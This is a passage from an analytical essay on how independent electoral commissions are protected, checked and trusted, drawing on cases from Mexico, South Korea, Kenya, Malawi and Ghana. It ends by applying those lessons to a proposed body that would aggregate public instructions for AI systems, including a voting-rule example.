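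In early October 2026, the commission still had no members. Stella reports that its staff continued to pay grants, train local officials and certify machines, and in September they approved the first open-source voting system. They could do this because earlier commissioners had delegated routine work to them. The staff cannot update the guidelines, hear appeals from manufacturers who lose their certification, or hire a new executive director. Barrow and Turley both expected little effect on the November midterms. A long vacancy would do more harm, since the guidelines would fall behind the technology and nobody could replace the senior staff as they left.

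*Slaughter* concerns federal officers, so it does not affect the state and local officials who run American elections. Its reasoning also does not easily apply to countries whose constitutions create an election commission outside the executive.

### Control over money and staff

If a commission has to ask a ministry for funds each year, the government can punish it by withholding money, even if its members have secure terms, and then blame it for the resulting problems. One solution is to let parliament decide the budget. In Britain, a committee chaired by the speaker of the House of Commons examines the Electoral Commission's budget. Canadian law goes further by letting the chief electoral officer spend what an election requires without waiting for parliament to vote the money. This matters most in countries where an election can come at short notice.

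Mexico's president does not control the electoral institute's budget, but the lower house approves it, and the president's party may control the house. The deputies cut about 4.9 billion pesos from the institute's request for 2022. In April 2022, the institute had to hold a national vote on whether President Andrés Manuel López Obrador should finish his term, which he had promoted. The law required as many polling stations as at the previous election, around 160,000, but the institute opened about 57,000. Turnout was about 18 percent, and López Obrador blamed the institute. The Supreme Court ruled that the deputies had not justified the cut, but only in June, after the vote.

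Morena replied that the institute was expensive, overpaid its officials and could have found savings. A commission can waste money, and a budget that nobody may question would protect waste as well as independence. Requiring parliament to publicly explain any cut, well before the election, would still allow savings but make it harder to disguise a punitive cut as a saving.

A governing party can also weaken a commission through its staff. In December 2022 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, failed to win the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional amendment to replace the National Electoral Institute with a body whose members voters would elect. His party then passed ordinary laws, known as "Plan B", which kept the institute's councillors but would have cut about 85 percent of its career service posts, by the institute's own count. The laws also dismissed its top administrator,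 whom the courts reinstated. The Supreme Court struck down Plan B in May and June 2023 because Congress had rushed it through without proper debate. Congress could still pass similar laws if it followed the correct procedure.

In October 2024, Congress made a smaller change that lasted. It let the institute's president appoint the heads of the main departments alone, which had previously required the agreement of eight of the eleven councillors. The old rule had often led to deadlock and left temporary heads in charge for long periods. The new rule prevents this, but it gives one councillor power over the people who do most of the work, which makes staggering the other ten seats less valuable. A default rule could have solved the same problem, for example by letting a smaller majority fill any post that had been vacant for three months.

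### What a constitution adds

Michael Pal, a Canadian legal scholar, argued in *Electoral Management Bodies as a Fourth Branch of Government* (2016) for treating election commissions as a branch of the state alongside the legislature, the executive and the courts. The case for writing them into the constitution is that a commission that exists only by statute depends on the majority in parliament, which has a stake in the next election. In Canada, for example, the governing party used the Fair Elections Act of 2014 to change the duties of Elections Canada without needing any opposition votes.

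Mexico's failed constitutional amendment of 2022 is good evidence for this view. President López Obrador had enough votes to pass ordinary laws but not to change the constitution, so he could attack the electoral institute's staff but not its council. Constitutional status is most useful to a commission when the government is in this position.

But a constitution protects a commission only in the areas it covers. India's constitution let parliament decide how commissioners are appointed, Venezuela's had no default rule for deadlock, and Tunisia's did not protect the commission from a president who ruled by decree. Such cases may help explain why Langford and colleagues found no significant link between constitutional status and confidence in elections.

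Constitutional status also doesn't protect a commission from parties that agree to amend the constitution. Mexico's electoral councillors had seven-year terms that ran until 2010. After the disputed election of 2006, the PRD blamed them for its defeat, and in 2007 the three main parties agreed on a constitutional amendment that ended most of their terms early. Six of the nine councillors, including the council's president, Luis Carlos Ugalde, left by August 2008.

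There was a real reason to replace the councillors, since the PRD had sponsored none of them. The amendment also introduced staggered nine-year terms, which gave their successors stronger formal protection. But the successors had seen that councillors could lose their jobs if they upset enough parties at once, even without committing misconduct. Applying the new rules as each term expired would have been a less damaging compromise, though the PRD might not have waited until 2010.

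Today the governing coalition alone may have enough votes to amend the constitution. In September 2024 it used its majorities to pass an amendment under which voters elect the country's judges. The institute's constitutional status now protects it mainly if the coalition is divided or a future government has fewer seats.

New Zealand is the usual counterexample to the view that a commission needs constitutional status, because its Electoral Commission rests on an ordinary statute and is widely trusted. Parliament created the present commission in 2010, when it took the running of elections away from the justice ministry. The statute requires the commission to act independently, and the House of Representatives recommends its members.

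People sometimes credit New Zealand's rule that core electoral provisions can change only with the votes of 75 percent of all members of parliament or a majority in a referendum. However, the rule does not cover the Electoral Commission. It protects six things:

- the three-year limit on a parliament's term;
- the Representation Commission, a separate body that draws the electoral boundaries;
- the division of the country into electorates;
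- the limit on how far their populations may differ;
- the voting age of 18;
- the method of voting, including the secret ballot.

The courts have read the list narrowly. In 2010, parliament voted by a simple majority to ban all sentenced prisoners from voting. Prisoners argued that the ban needed a 75 percent majority, but in 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the 75 percent requirement protected only the voting age, not the rest of the law on who may vote.

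The 75 percent rule does not cover its own repeal either, so a simple majority could legally remove it. It has survived in one form or another since 1956 because the main parties treat it as binding. Their restraint also protects the Electoral Commission, which has no special legal status.

New Zealand therefore shows that a commission can stay independent without constitutional status as long as parties don't interfere with it. It is a weaker argument against Pal's proposal in countries where parties have started to interfere. Constitutional protection has to be adopted before that happens, because a government that already wants to control the commission will not vote to protect it.

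## What checks a commission, and what can replace it when it fails?

Rules that stop a government from controlling an electoral commission can also leave nobody able to examine it. The commission may then waste money or hire its officials' relatives for years before anyone stops it. The safest remedy is scrutiny by outsiders who do not answer to the government. Some of these outsiders, mainly courts and the press, can keep elections fairly clean even where the government has captured the commission.

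### South Korea's commission and its auditors

South Korea set up its National Election Commission after a fraudulent presidential election in March 1960, and the constitution guarantees its independence. In 2023 senior officials were accused of arranging jobs at the commission for their children. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor under the president, investigated. The Korea Herald's *Blind spot* (2025) reports that election commissions around the country had recruited experienced staff 291 times in ten years. The auditors found 878 irregularities, at least one in every recruitment, and asked for disciplinary action against 32 current and former officials.

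The commission had agreed to the inspection, but it also asked the Constitutional Court whether the auditors had the right to conduct it. In February 2025, all eight justices ruled that they did not. The court held that an executive agency may not inspect the work of an independent constitutional body, and it told the commission to prevent wrongdoing through internal audits, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Not Subject to Board of Audit and Inspection's Duty Inspection*. Executive interference was a real danger, since less than three months earlier President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and sent soldiers into the commission's offices, saying he suspected election fraud. But internal audits are a weak check on wrongdoing when the suspects include the people in charge of the commission.

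The ruling also undid some of the punishments. One employee had allegedly appointed two ineligible candidates in October 2021 and received a reprimand in April 2025. South Korean law sets a three-year limit for disciplining a civil servant, but a state audit suspends that limit. Herald Business reports that a Seoul court cancelled the reprimand because an unlawful audit could not suspend the limit and the three years had run out. The commission has appealed. It had planned its own investigation, which would have avoided the problem, but dropped it when it accepted the auditors. In June 2026 a different panel of judges at the same court ruled in favour of a recruit whose appointment the commission had cancelled. The auditors had refused to hand over their records, and the judges held this against them, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026).

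On 3 June 2026, dozens of polling stations ran out of ballot papers during Korea's local elections because the commission had underestimated turnout. The auditors said that the 2025 ruling prevented them from inspecting what had gone wrong. Yi (2026), in *Why Korea's election watchdog became untouchable*, attributes the shortage to complacency bred by the commission's independence. That is possible, but ministries also misjudge turnout, and one election is not enough to tell whether the cause was complacency or an ordinary forecasting mistake.

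The allowances paid to commissioners are better evidence for Yi's argument. According to The Korea Herald's *Special counsel raids NEC headquarters over improper stipends* (2026), investigators suspect that since 2020 the commission has unlawfully paid its nine commissioners about 906 million won ($677,000) in monthly allowances. It allegedly kept paying them after the auditors and the National Assembly pointed out that the allowances had no legal basis. If that is true, neither body was able to make the commission stop.

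South Korea still had several ways to investigate the commission. The auditors could check its accounts, and in July they sent 42 people to examine its spending since 2022. The commission's own fact-finding panel recommended a criminal investigation of its former chair. The National Assembly opened an inquiry and on 30 July passed a law creating a special counsel, an independent prosecutor for one set of allegations.

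The news site iNews24 (2026) describes how the law kept either party from choosing the investigator:

1. The government and opposition sides each name three members of a panel.
2. The national bar association and the association of law schools each propose three candidates to it.
3. Both sides must agree on two of the six.
4. The president appoints one of the two.

The special counsel has up to 150 days and 166 staff, and must cover 12 subjects, including the ballot shortage, hiring and the security of the commission's computer systems. The opposition had insisted on including the commission's servers, while the ruling party feared that an unlimited search would feed rumours of rigged elections. The team began work in September. In late October it planned to examine 2.47 million ballots in front of observers and journalists, and stressed that this was not a recount, according to The Korea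 Times' *Special counsel to inspect 2.5 mil. ballots in local elections shortage probe* (2026).

These investigations were thorough, but they came only after voters had found no ballot papers. The 2025 ruling had removed the routine inspection that might have found problems earlier, and politicians now disagree about how to replace it. One bill would put the commission back under the state auditors, as it was before the court rejected that arrangement, but an ordinary law may not be able to override a ruling based on the constitution. The ruling party has proposed an audit committee of outside members, and the main opposition party has proposed a special inspector general. Either could do the auditors' work without giving it to an agency under the president, provided the government does not choose the inspectors.

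### When other institutions make up for a weak commission

Outside scrutiny matters even more when the commission favours the government. In Birch and Van Ham's study of 1,047 elections, free courts, media and civil society all went with cleaner elections, as an autonomous commission did. Birch and Van Ham then tested whether these three could substitute for the commission. In simplified form, their equation is

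I = a + bA + cX + dAX

where I is the integrity of the election, A is the commission's autonomy from 0 to 4, and X is the freedom of the courts, the media or civil society on a three-point scale. One extra point of X changes integrity by c + dA. If the other institutions can substitute for the commission, c should be positive and d negative, so that they help most where autonomy is low.

Birch and Van Ham found this pattern for courts, civil society and the media. The effects of courts and civil society were strong under the most subservient commissions but lost statistical significance at an autonomy score of about 2, where experts see some freedom and some bias. The effect of the media remained significant up to a score of about 3, where the commission is almost always impartial. About a third of the elections scored below 2 and 57 percent scored below 3, so the results do not depend on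 a few extreme cases.

All three results held when Birch and Van Ham left out the Western liberal democracies. Other checks weakened some of them.

| Check on the result | Courts | Media | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is partial freedom enough to help? | No | Yes | No |
| Using V-Dem's ratings of the three institutions | Holds | Holds | No longer significant |
| Adding elections from before 1990 | Holds | Holds | No longer significant |
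| Testing whether a few countries drive the result | Weaker, still significant | Holds | Holds |

The evidence is therefore best for the media, fairly good for courts and doubtful for civil society. One reason for the doubt may be that Birch and Van Ham measured civil society by the general freedom to assemble and form associations, since they had no worldwide data on groups that work on elections.

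The weaker effect of a free press under an autonomous commission could partly reflect the limits of the integrity scale. Elections under such commissions are often already close to the top of the scale, so a free press has little left to improve. If free courts matter less under an autonomous commission, then the commission's autonomy also matters less where courts are free. It matters most in countries with no other protection, which are also where governments can most easily take it away.

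### The Gambia

Birch and Van Ham's example of courts making up for a weak commission is The Gambia, a small West African country where Yahya Jammeh seized power in 1994. The 1996 constitution let the president choose the members of the electoral commission, and its autonomy score rarely rose above 1.5. Independent newspapers and broadcasters faced high licence fees, harassment and threats of closure, and civil society was weak, but the courts stayed relatively free of political control.

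In September 2005, The Gambia was about to hold by-elections in four constituencies. The commission decided that people missing from the main register could vote if they brought a valid voter card. Four opposition leaders argued in court that this would let ineligible people vote. The day before the by-elections, the High Court agreed that the practice could enable fraud and banned it. The judges only had to decide whether one rule was lawful, without taking over the commission or proving that it was biased.

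The ruling shows how a court can help, but it is weak evidence that courts kept Gambian elections clean. Birch and Van Ham rate integrity as relatively high between 2002 and 2011, yet Jammeh's party won comfortably throughout. Before the 2011 presidential election, the West African regional bloc ECOWAS refused to send observers because it thought intimidation had already made a fair vote impossible.

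In December 2016 the Gambia's electoral commission, which had long looked captured, honestly reported that Jammeh had lost the presidential election. He conceded, changed his mind a week later and petitioned the Supreme Court, which could not hear the case because it did not have enough judges. He left the country in January 2017 as West African troops moved in.

Birch and Van Ham also describe Madagascar, where private radio stations helped the opposition expose misconduct, and Guinea-Bissau, where a coalition of about 40 civic groups informally observed the 2005 election. Both countries held reasonably clean elections under partisan commissions, but both also had military coups or army-backed seizures of power, which election monitoring could not prevent.

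### Can legal reform of the courts deter fraud?

Advice to rely on free courts is of little use to a country that does not have them, so Harvey asked in *Can Courts in Nondemocracies Deter Election Fraud?* (2022) whether strengthening courts on paper is enough to deter fraud. The study covers 1,009 election years in 130 countries between 1945 and 2014, excluding liberal democracies. In 165 cases, the country had strengthened its courts in the year before the election, for example by moving the appointment of judges from a ministry to a judicial council.

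Governments that reform their courts may differ from those that do not. To reduce the effect of such differences, Harvey gave more weight to non-reform elections that most resembled elections with a reform. After weighting, the two groups had the same averages for characteristics such as press freedom, earlier judicial independence and political competition. Harvey then compared each country with itself over time.

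Judicial reform was associated with less ballot-stuffing and falsification where the ruling party faced little competition. In a typical authoritarian country with a weak opposition, fraud fell by about 12 percent of the scale's full range. Reform had no clear effect in more competitive countries.

In Harvey's explanation, opposition groups file more lawsuits when the courts look stronger, even if they expect to lose most of them. A secure ruling party can tolerate some defeats in court, because fairly independent courts also reassure investors and help it monitor its own officials. But the people who stuff ballot boxes may face a fine or worse even if their party wins. After Russia's 2016 election, more than 1,000 of the ruling party's agents received penalties. When a party fears losing power, it has more reason to pressure the judges, and the courts no longer deter fraud.

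Harvey also found no improvement in countries where special electoral courts heard these cases. A ruling party can keep a special court obedient while leaving ordinary judges fairly free, so reforms of the ordinary courts do not affect election officials. The study did not cover democracies like Costa Rica, so it does not show that electoral courts are a bad idea there.

This finding has limits because V-Dem's experts rated both the reforms and the fraud, and a government that empowers judges may already have decided to cheat less. The improvement also faded at later elections and was smallest in close races, where fraud is most likely to change the winner. However, Harvey found that in uncompetitive countries, reform roughly doubled the chance of a transition to democracy at the next election, so a small legal change may sometimes weaken a ruling party more than the party expected.

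### Two presidential elections that judges annulled

Harvey left out cases in which high courts annulled whole elections, because the stakes are so high that judges may behave differently. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election in 2017, the first time a court in Africa had done so, and Malawi's Constitutional Court did the same in 2020. Both courts overturned a sitting president's victory, but the repeat elections went very differently.

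In August 2017, Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54 percent to 45. Officials were supposed to record the votes on a form at each polling station, add up those votes on constituency forms, and use the constituency totals to calculate the national result. Odinga's lawyers showed that the commission had announced the winner before it had received all the polling-station forms. When court staff examined the constituency forms, some lacked watermarks, serial numbers or signatures.

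The Kenyan judges also ordered the commission to give experts access to its computer servers, because Odinga alleged that someone had tampered with the results. The commission did not fully comply, and the court treated this as evidence against it. The court annulled the election by four votes to two. It held that the process had broken the constitution and the election law so badly that nobody could rely on the result, but it did not find that Odinga had won.

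In May 2019, Malawi's commission declared that President Peter Mutharika had won with 39 percent of the vote, ahead of Lazarus Chakwera with 35 percent. The opposition challenged the result in court, and large protests continued for months. The evidence was mostly tally sheets that the commission had accepted even though many had altered figures, often changed with correction fluid, and others were duplicates or lacked signatures. Five judges unanimously annulled the election in February 2020.

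| | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Time from declared result to ruling | Three weeks | About eight months |
| Order for a new election | Within 60 days | Within 150 days |
| Other orders | None that replaced the commission | The winner needs more than half the vote; parliament must examine the commissioners' competence |
| Who ran the new election | Mostly the same commissioners | A new chair and a largely new commission |
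| Opposition | Boycotted | United behind Chakwera |
| Result | Kenyatta won with 98 percent | Chakwera won with about 59 percent |

Kenya's commission accepted the ruling but could not agree on what to change. Its chair, Wafula Chebukati, said other commissioners had voted down his proposals and that he could not guarantee a credible election. One commissioner fled to the United States and resigned. Odinga withdrew because the commission had not made the changes he demanded, and turnout fell from about 79 percent to 39. The Supreme Court upheld the result of the second election.

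Malawi's commission and Mutharika appealed together and lost. A parliamentary committee found the commissioners incompetent, but Mutharika refused to dismiss them. The chair, Jane Ansah, resigned in May 2020, and the other commissioners' terms ended in early June. Mutharika appointed a new chair about two weeks before the vote, and the new commission declared his defeat.

New leadership at the commission probably helped in Malawi, though two cases are too few to tell how much. Malawi's new majority rule also gave the opposition parties a reason to unite, and Chakwera had a good chance of winning. In Kenya, Odinga had less reason to take part in an election he expected to lose. Malawi's judges also had more time to examine evidence, but the delay meant that Mutharika governed for over a year on the basis of an invalid result.

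In both countries, the petitioners succeeded because judges could examine paper records of the vote and did not have to trust the commission's account or the opposition's. But an annulment only returns the election to a commission, and a court that finds the commission unfit still needs someone to run the next vote.

### Scrutiny without control

A government can control a commission if it can give the commission orders or punish it for its decisions. The government gains much less power when outsiders can only see the commission's records, question its members or ask a judge to review a decision. Accountability is therefore safest when the people who inspect the commission cannot direct it and are not chosen by the government.

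| Form of accountability | What it can reveal | How a government could abuse or defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results by polling station | False totals and altered forms | Order the commission to withhold the forms |
| Reporting to a cross-party committee | Waste, poor planning, unfair hiring | Use a majority on the committee to harass or protect the commission |
| Review by the courts | Unlawful rules and decisions | Appoint friendly judges, or ignore the ruling |

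Publishing results by polling station gives the government no power at all, because everyone receives the same information. Anyone can check the national total by adding up the forms. To find out whether officials altered a form, people must compare it with a copy that party agents or observers made at the count. They do not need to check every station. Suppose a commission has changed 2 percent of its forms, and a newspaper compares 200 randomly chosen forms with reliable copies. The chance of finding at least one false form is

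1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

Publishing results forms works best if the law requires it before the commission declares a winner, while candidates still have time to go to court. Kenya's commission did not publish all the forms before declaring a winner in 2017. In 2022 it posted them online, which helped the Supreme Court reject false accusations of fraud. However, accurate forms do not show whether officials wrongly struck voters from the roll or kept candidates off the ballot.

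A parliamentary committee can examine those decisions, along with budgets and staffing. It should be able to demand documents and question commissioners in public, but not to tell them how to decide a case or dismiss them by a simple majority. It should include members of all the main parties, and an opposition chair would make it harder for the government to suppress an embarrassing report. The allowances in South Korea show why reports alone are not enough. If the commission rejects a finding that it is breaking the law, the committee or an independent auditor should be able to take the dispute to court.

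Judges are better placed to give binding orders, because they can act only on a complaint and must give legal reasons for their decisions. Their review needs short deadlines before the vote, as in The Gambia in 2005, and enough time afterwards to examine the evidence. It also needs a rule for commissions that hide their records. The Kenyan court's approach was sensible, because a commission that could win by withholding evidence would have an incentive to withhold it. But courts depend on others to carry out their rulings. In 2024, Tunisia's commission ignored court orders to put three candidates back on the ballot.

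## Do voters and losing parties trust elections more when the commission is independent?

People tend to trust elections more where the commission acts independently in practice. Legal independence may reassure politicians, but it does little to increase ordinary voters' trust. People who supported the loser generally trust the count less than people who supported the winner.

### When people misjudge an election

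Public trust in an election does not always match its integrity. Norris (2024), in *Big Little Election Lies*, calls people who doubt trustworthy elections cynical and people who trust flawed ones credulous. Both mistakes can do damage. Donovan and Bowler (2026), in *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections*, cite the United States in 2021 and Brazil in 2023, where supporters of a defeated president rejected the result and turned to violence.

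Tanzanians' trust in their election commission may have been misplaced. In 2024, 79 percent said they trusted it, the highest share in the 37 countries where Afrobarometer, a pan-African research network, asked the question (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland 2026, *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*). Opposition leaders were jailed around the 2025 election, and there were reports of widespread manipulation and violence.

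Kerr and Lührmann (2016), in *Public Trust in Elections*, give three reasons why people might express trust in a rigged election. Some are afraid to tell an interviewer what they think. Some judge the election by how well the government runs the country, as many Russians did after the manipulated parliamentary election of 2007. Others have not heard about the manipulation.

### Legal independence and the role of parties

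Birch (2008), in *Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes*, used surveys from 28 elections and found that voters had less confidence in elections where the commission was formally independent. They had more confidence under proportional representation and where the state funded political parties. Selection may explain the lower confidence under independent commissions, since countries with distrusted elections are more likely to create them. With only 28 elections, a few countries with trusted civil servants could also strongly influence the result.

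Africa also shows that the independent model does not guarantee trust. Nearly every country south of the Sahara has it, but Malephane and colleagues found that on average only 38 percent of people trusted their commission "somewhat" or "a lot".

A commission's design seems to affect politicians' trust in elections more than voters' trust. *Trust in Elections and the Institutional Design of Electoral Authorities* (Rosas 2010) compares surveys of citizens and legislators across Latin America. Legislators had more confidence in elections where the commission was politically autonomous, but the effect was weaker among citizens. One likely reason is that legislators know how the commissioners were chosen, while most voters have no reason to follow appointments. Legislators' opinions matter because party leaders decide whether to dispute a result. But legislators have all won a seat, so they may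 trust elections more than losing candidates do.

*Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections*, a report by IFES, an American organisation that assists election authorities, found a clearer effect on the public. In 18 Latin American countries, people had more confidence in commissions that were non-partisan and independent. The two findings are compatible because people can have confidence in a commission and still doubt an election for other reasons, such as vote-buying.

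Other research suggests that losing parties are more likely to accept a result if they had a say in who runs the election. In *When, where and under what conditions are election results accepted?*, Lara Otaola (2018) compared elections whose results parties accepted with those they challenged. A free and fair election was necessary for acceptance but not enough. The parties also had to support the electoral institutions, and the results had to be transparent.

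In *To include or not to include?*, Lara Otaola ranked Latin American countries on a four-level scale by how much parties participated in appointing commissioners, then compared the rankings with legislators' confidence in elections. Including parties could raise confidence, but some ways of including them worked better than others. Trelles (2026) also argues in *Why Elections Need Parties* that involving parties can strengthen a commission, based on more than a decade of fieldwork in Latin America and Africa.

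These findings seem to contradict Rosas, but a commission can be autonomous even if parties choose its members, as they did for Mexico's 1996 council. Parties that helped choose a council can use it to watch each other, and will find it harder to disown after a defeat. Trust could also be the cause rather than the result, since parties that already trust each other will find it easier to share appointments.

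### Free commissions raise trust and free media lower it

Kerr and Lührmann tested whether a commission's actual autonomy affects public trust. They combined two international surveys, which covered 59,904 respondents and 47 elections between 2008 and 2015. The surveys asked how often votes in the country's elections "are counted fairly", and Kerr and Lührmann scored the answers from 1 (not at all often) to 4 (very often). The average score was 2.8.

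Their main result, in simplified form, is

T = a + 0.33A − 0.43M + 0.30W

where T is a person's trust in the count, A is V-Dem's rating of the commission's autonomy from 0 to 4, and M is V-Dem's rating from 0 to 3 of how many major news outlets routinely criticise the government. W is 1 if the person supported the winner and 0 otherwise. The full model also includes national income, the electoral system, and personal characteristics such as education and poverty.

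One extra point of commission autonomy is associated with about as much extra trust in elections as having supported the winner. Trust is lower where the media are more critical, probably because people hear more about what went wrong.

Kerr and Lührmann also expected autonomy to matter less where the media are not free, because people there learn little about how the commission behaves. In a second model, one extra point of autonomy raised trust by about 0.42 points in the country with the most critical media and by about 0.17 points in the country with the least critical. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, so autonomy may not raise trust where the media are uncritical.

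This second finding is much weaker than the main finding about autonomy. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and few countries in the sample scored near the bottom of the media freedom scale. The main finding held when Kerr and Lührmann left out one election at a time, and the ratings of commissions came from experts, while the reports of trust came from separate survey respondents. But the study compares different countries, so it does not show that trust rises when a particular country makes its commission more autonomous.

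### Why high trust is weak evidence of a clean election

A rigged election can earn more trust than a clean one if the government also controls the news. Suppose one country scores 1 for both commission autonomy and media criticism, and another scores 3 for both. In Kerr and Lührmann's main model, the second country's more autonomous commission raises trust by about 0.65 points, but its more critical media lower it by about 0.86, so its people trust the count slightly less than people in the first country do.

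Rwanda averaged 3.08 in surveys of trust in the count, higher than Mexico (2.57) and Romania (2.32). Yet Kerr and Lührmann describe blatant manipulation in Rwanda without a public outcry.

Public trust is a better guide to election integrity in democracies than elsewhere. Donovan and Bowler compared 38 democracies and found a correlation of 0.47 between public confidence in elections and experts' ratings of election integrity. They found a weaker correlation in a larger sample that included non-democracies. Even among democracies, confidence reflects much more than the quality of elections, since people who lack confidence in elections also tend to lack confidence in banks, universities and the press.

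Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the World Values Survey, only 41 percent of Americans expressed confidence in elections, but 78 percent thought votes were counted fairly at least "fairly often." Many of the doubters were probably thinking about money, since 65 percent said that rich people often buy elections. An independent commission can protect the count, but it may have no power over campaign spending.

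A government that frees its electoral commission and its press at the same time may get little credit from the public, because journalists will report problems they once had to ignore. A fall in trust after such a reform does not show that the reform failed.

### Winners, losers and non-partisan officials

Expecting to win or lose can affect people's views of an election before the votes are counted. Donovan and Bowler cite research on Brazil's 2022 election that found less confidence among supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro who expected him to lose. Bolsonaro had told them that the election was rigged. When leaders make such accusations, a commission can do its job well and still lose the trust of many voters. In Canada, Lavigne, Garnett and Bridgman (2026), in *(Mis)information, Polarization, and Trust in Elections*, found that trust in election authorities had fallen significantly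 among part of the electorate since 2019.

It is unclear how much good administration can narrow the gap in trust between winners and losers. Donovan and Bowler report that an American study by Ritter found a smaller gap in counties that ran elections better. Another, by DeRagon and Tolbert, found no link between how well a state ran its elections and how much people trusted them. The results may differ because voters notice a long queue at their own polling place but not the average performance of their state.

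Non-partisan election administration is a popular idea in the United States. IVN's *We expect election referees to be neutral*, an opinion piece, cites a 2024 survey in which 76 percent of all respondents and 70 percent of Republicans wanted officials selected on a non-partisan basis. But people who support the reform in principle may still distrust the officials it produces when their candidate loses.

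Thompson (2024), who also worked on the study of county clerks, considers it an open question whether non-partisan officials would increase public confidence. A partisan official gives the other side a reason for suspicion, but a Republican official may be the best person to convince Republicans that their candidate lost, and a non-partisan system would lose that advantage.

Experiments have not settled whether independent commissions increase trust in elections. In *Can Institutional Reform Protect Election Certification?*, Butler and Harden (2024) used a nationally representative sample of Americans to test the effect of non-partisan certification, in which officials without a party role confirm the results. They argue that it would protect politicians from voters who want them to overturn an election. However, they measured approval of elected officials, not trust in elections, so the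 experiment does not show whether losers would find the result more believable.

A cheaper approach is for the existing officials to explain their work. *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization* draws on work with officials in four American states who had made videos about how elections are run. People who watched such videos, both Republicans and Democrats, reported more trust. But they watched them in a survey, where the videos didn't have to compete with everything else in a campaign. Donovan and Bowler describe a large field study in Texas in which similar messages had no effect on conservatives' trust in the count.

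### How Ghana's commission lost its reputation

Three-quarters of Ghanaians trusted their electoral commission in 2005 (Asante-Darko 2024, *Ghanaians want fair and competitive elections, but mistrust the electoral commission*). By August 2024, only 28 percent did (Malephane and colleagues).

| Year of survey | Trust the commission "somewhat" or "a lot" | Call the last election largely free and fair |
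|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 63% | 62% |
| 2002 | 49% | – |
| 2005 | 75% | 77% |
| 2008 | 67% | 83% |
| 2012 | 59% | 80% |
| 2014 | 37% | 46% |
| 2017 | 54% | 87% |
| 2019 | 52% | 81% |
| 2022 | 33% | 64% |
| 2024 | 28% | 60% |

In the 1990s and 2000s, the commission used a committee to get the parties to agree on how to run elections. Campion and Jega's study, which The Conversation summarises, found that this committee became less effective as the two main parties grew more hostile. The parties took their disagreements to the courts and the media instead, and whichever party was in opposition routinely attacked the commission's credibility. The lawsuits also damaged the commission's reputation for competence.

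Trust first fell sharply after the 2012 presidential election, when the losing side asked the Supreme Court to overturn the result, the first such challenge since the return to multiparty rule in 1992. Trust partly recovered after the opposition won in 2016 but never returned to its earlier level. It was lower again after the dismissal of the commission's chair in 2018 and the disputed election of 2020. In 2023, civic groups criticised two of President Akufo-Addo's appointments to the commission as partisan.

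In the 2022 survey, 80 percent of the ruling party's supporters called Ghana's 2020 election largely free and fair, compared with 51 percent of opposition supporters. Half of the ruling party's supporters trusted the commission, compared with 23 percent of opposition supporters. Since half of the winning side also distrusted the commission, disappointment at losing cannot fully explain the distrust. It may partly reflect a wider loss of faith in the state, because Asante-Darko found that Ghanaians trusted the president and parliament no more than the commission.

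Campion and Jega attribute the decline of Ghana's commission to polarisation rather than direct government interference. The two are hard to separate, because the parties fought over appointments that the president had the power to make. A hostile opposition would probably have complained about any commissioner, but the 2018 dismissals gave it a stronger case.

In 2024, more than twice as many Ghanaians considered the last election fair as trusted the commission. They may have believed that party agents, courts and journalists would catch serious fraud even if the commission did not. These figures, which Malephane and colleagues published in February 2026, predate the opposition's victory in December 2024. After the opposition won in 2016, trust in the commission was 17 points higher than in the previous survey, so it may have risen again since 2024. The losing side's trust in the commission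 after the next close election will be the harder test.

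## Which lessons carry over to a body that would collect humanity's instructions to AI?

The election lessons about outside checks and default rules carry over best to a body that would collect humanity's instructions and pass them to AI systems, while appointment by rivals and staggered terms carry over only in part. No such body exists yet. Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but the companies chose whom to ask and decided what to do with the answers. A global body would face the same conflict of interest as an election commission, because the companies and governments that control AI would gain the most from controlling the body. Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards on such a body, so applying them is an inference from the election evidence.

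### What the body would have to do

The body would have four tasks:

- deciding who is consulted;
- setting the question;
- gathering the answers and combining them;
- passing the result to a company that develops AI, or directly to a powerful AI system.

Whoever performs any of these tasks can tilt the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that included all four. The company wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English and a third of whom were in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might disagree, and participants ranked four possible answers to each but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

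An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and AI models drafted changes to reduce these disagreements. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges this, along with the small sample, the influence of its choice of prompts and the doubtful legitimacy of a process with so many automated steps.

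Even honest organisers must choose a rule for combining the answers, and that choice can decide the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It gives an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three possible instructions to an AI.

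| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and passes those six votes to the voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
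- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which goes round in a circle. The rule ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

An organiser who picked the rule after seeing the answers could therefore choose any of the three. Thailand's election commission had similar freedom in 2019, when it chose its formula for allocating seats after the vote. The election evidence suggests that the body should publish its rule before anyone answers.

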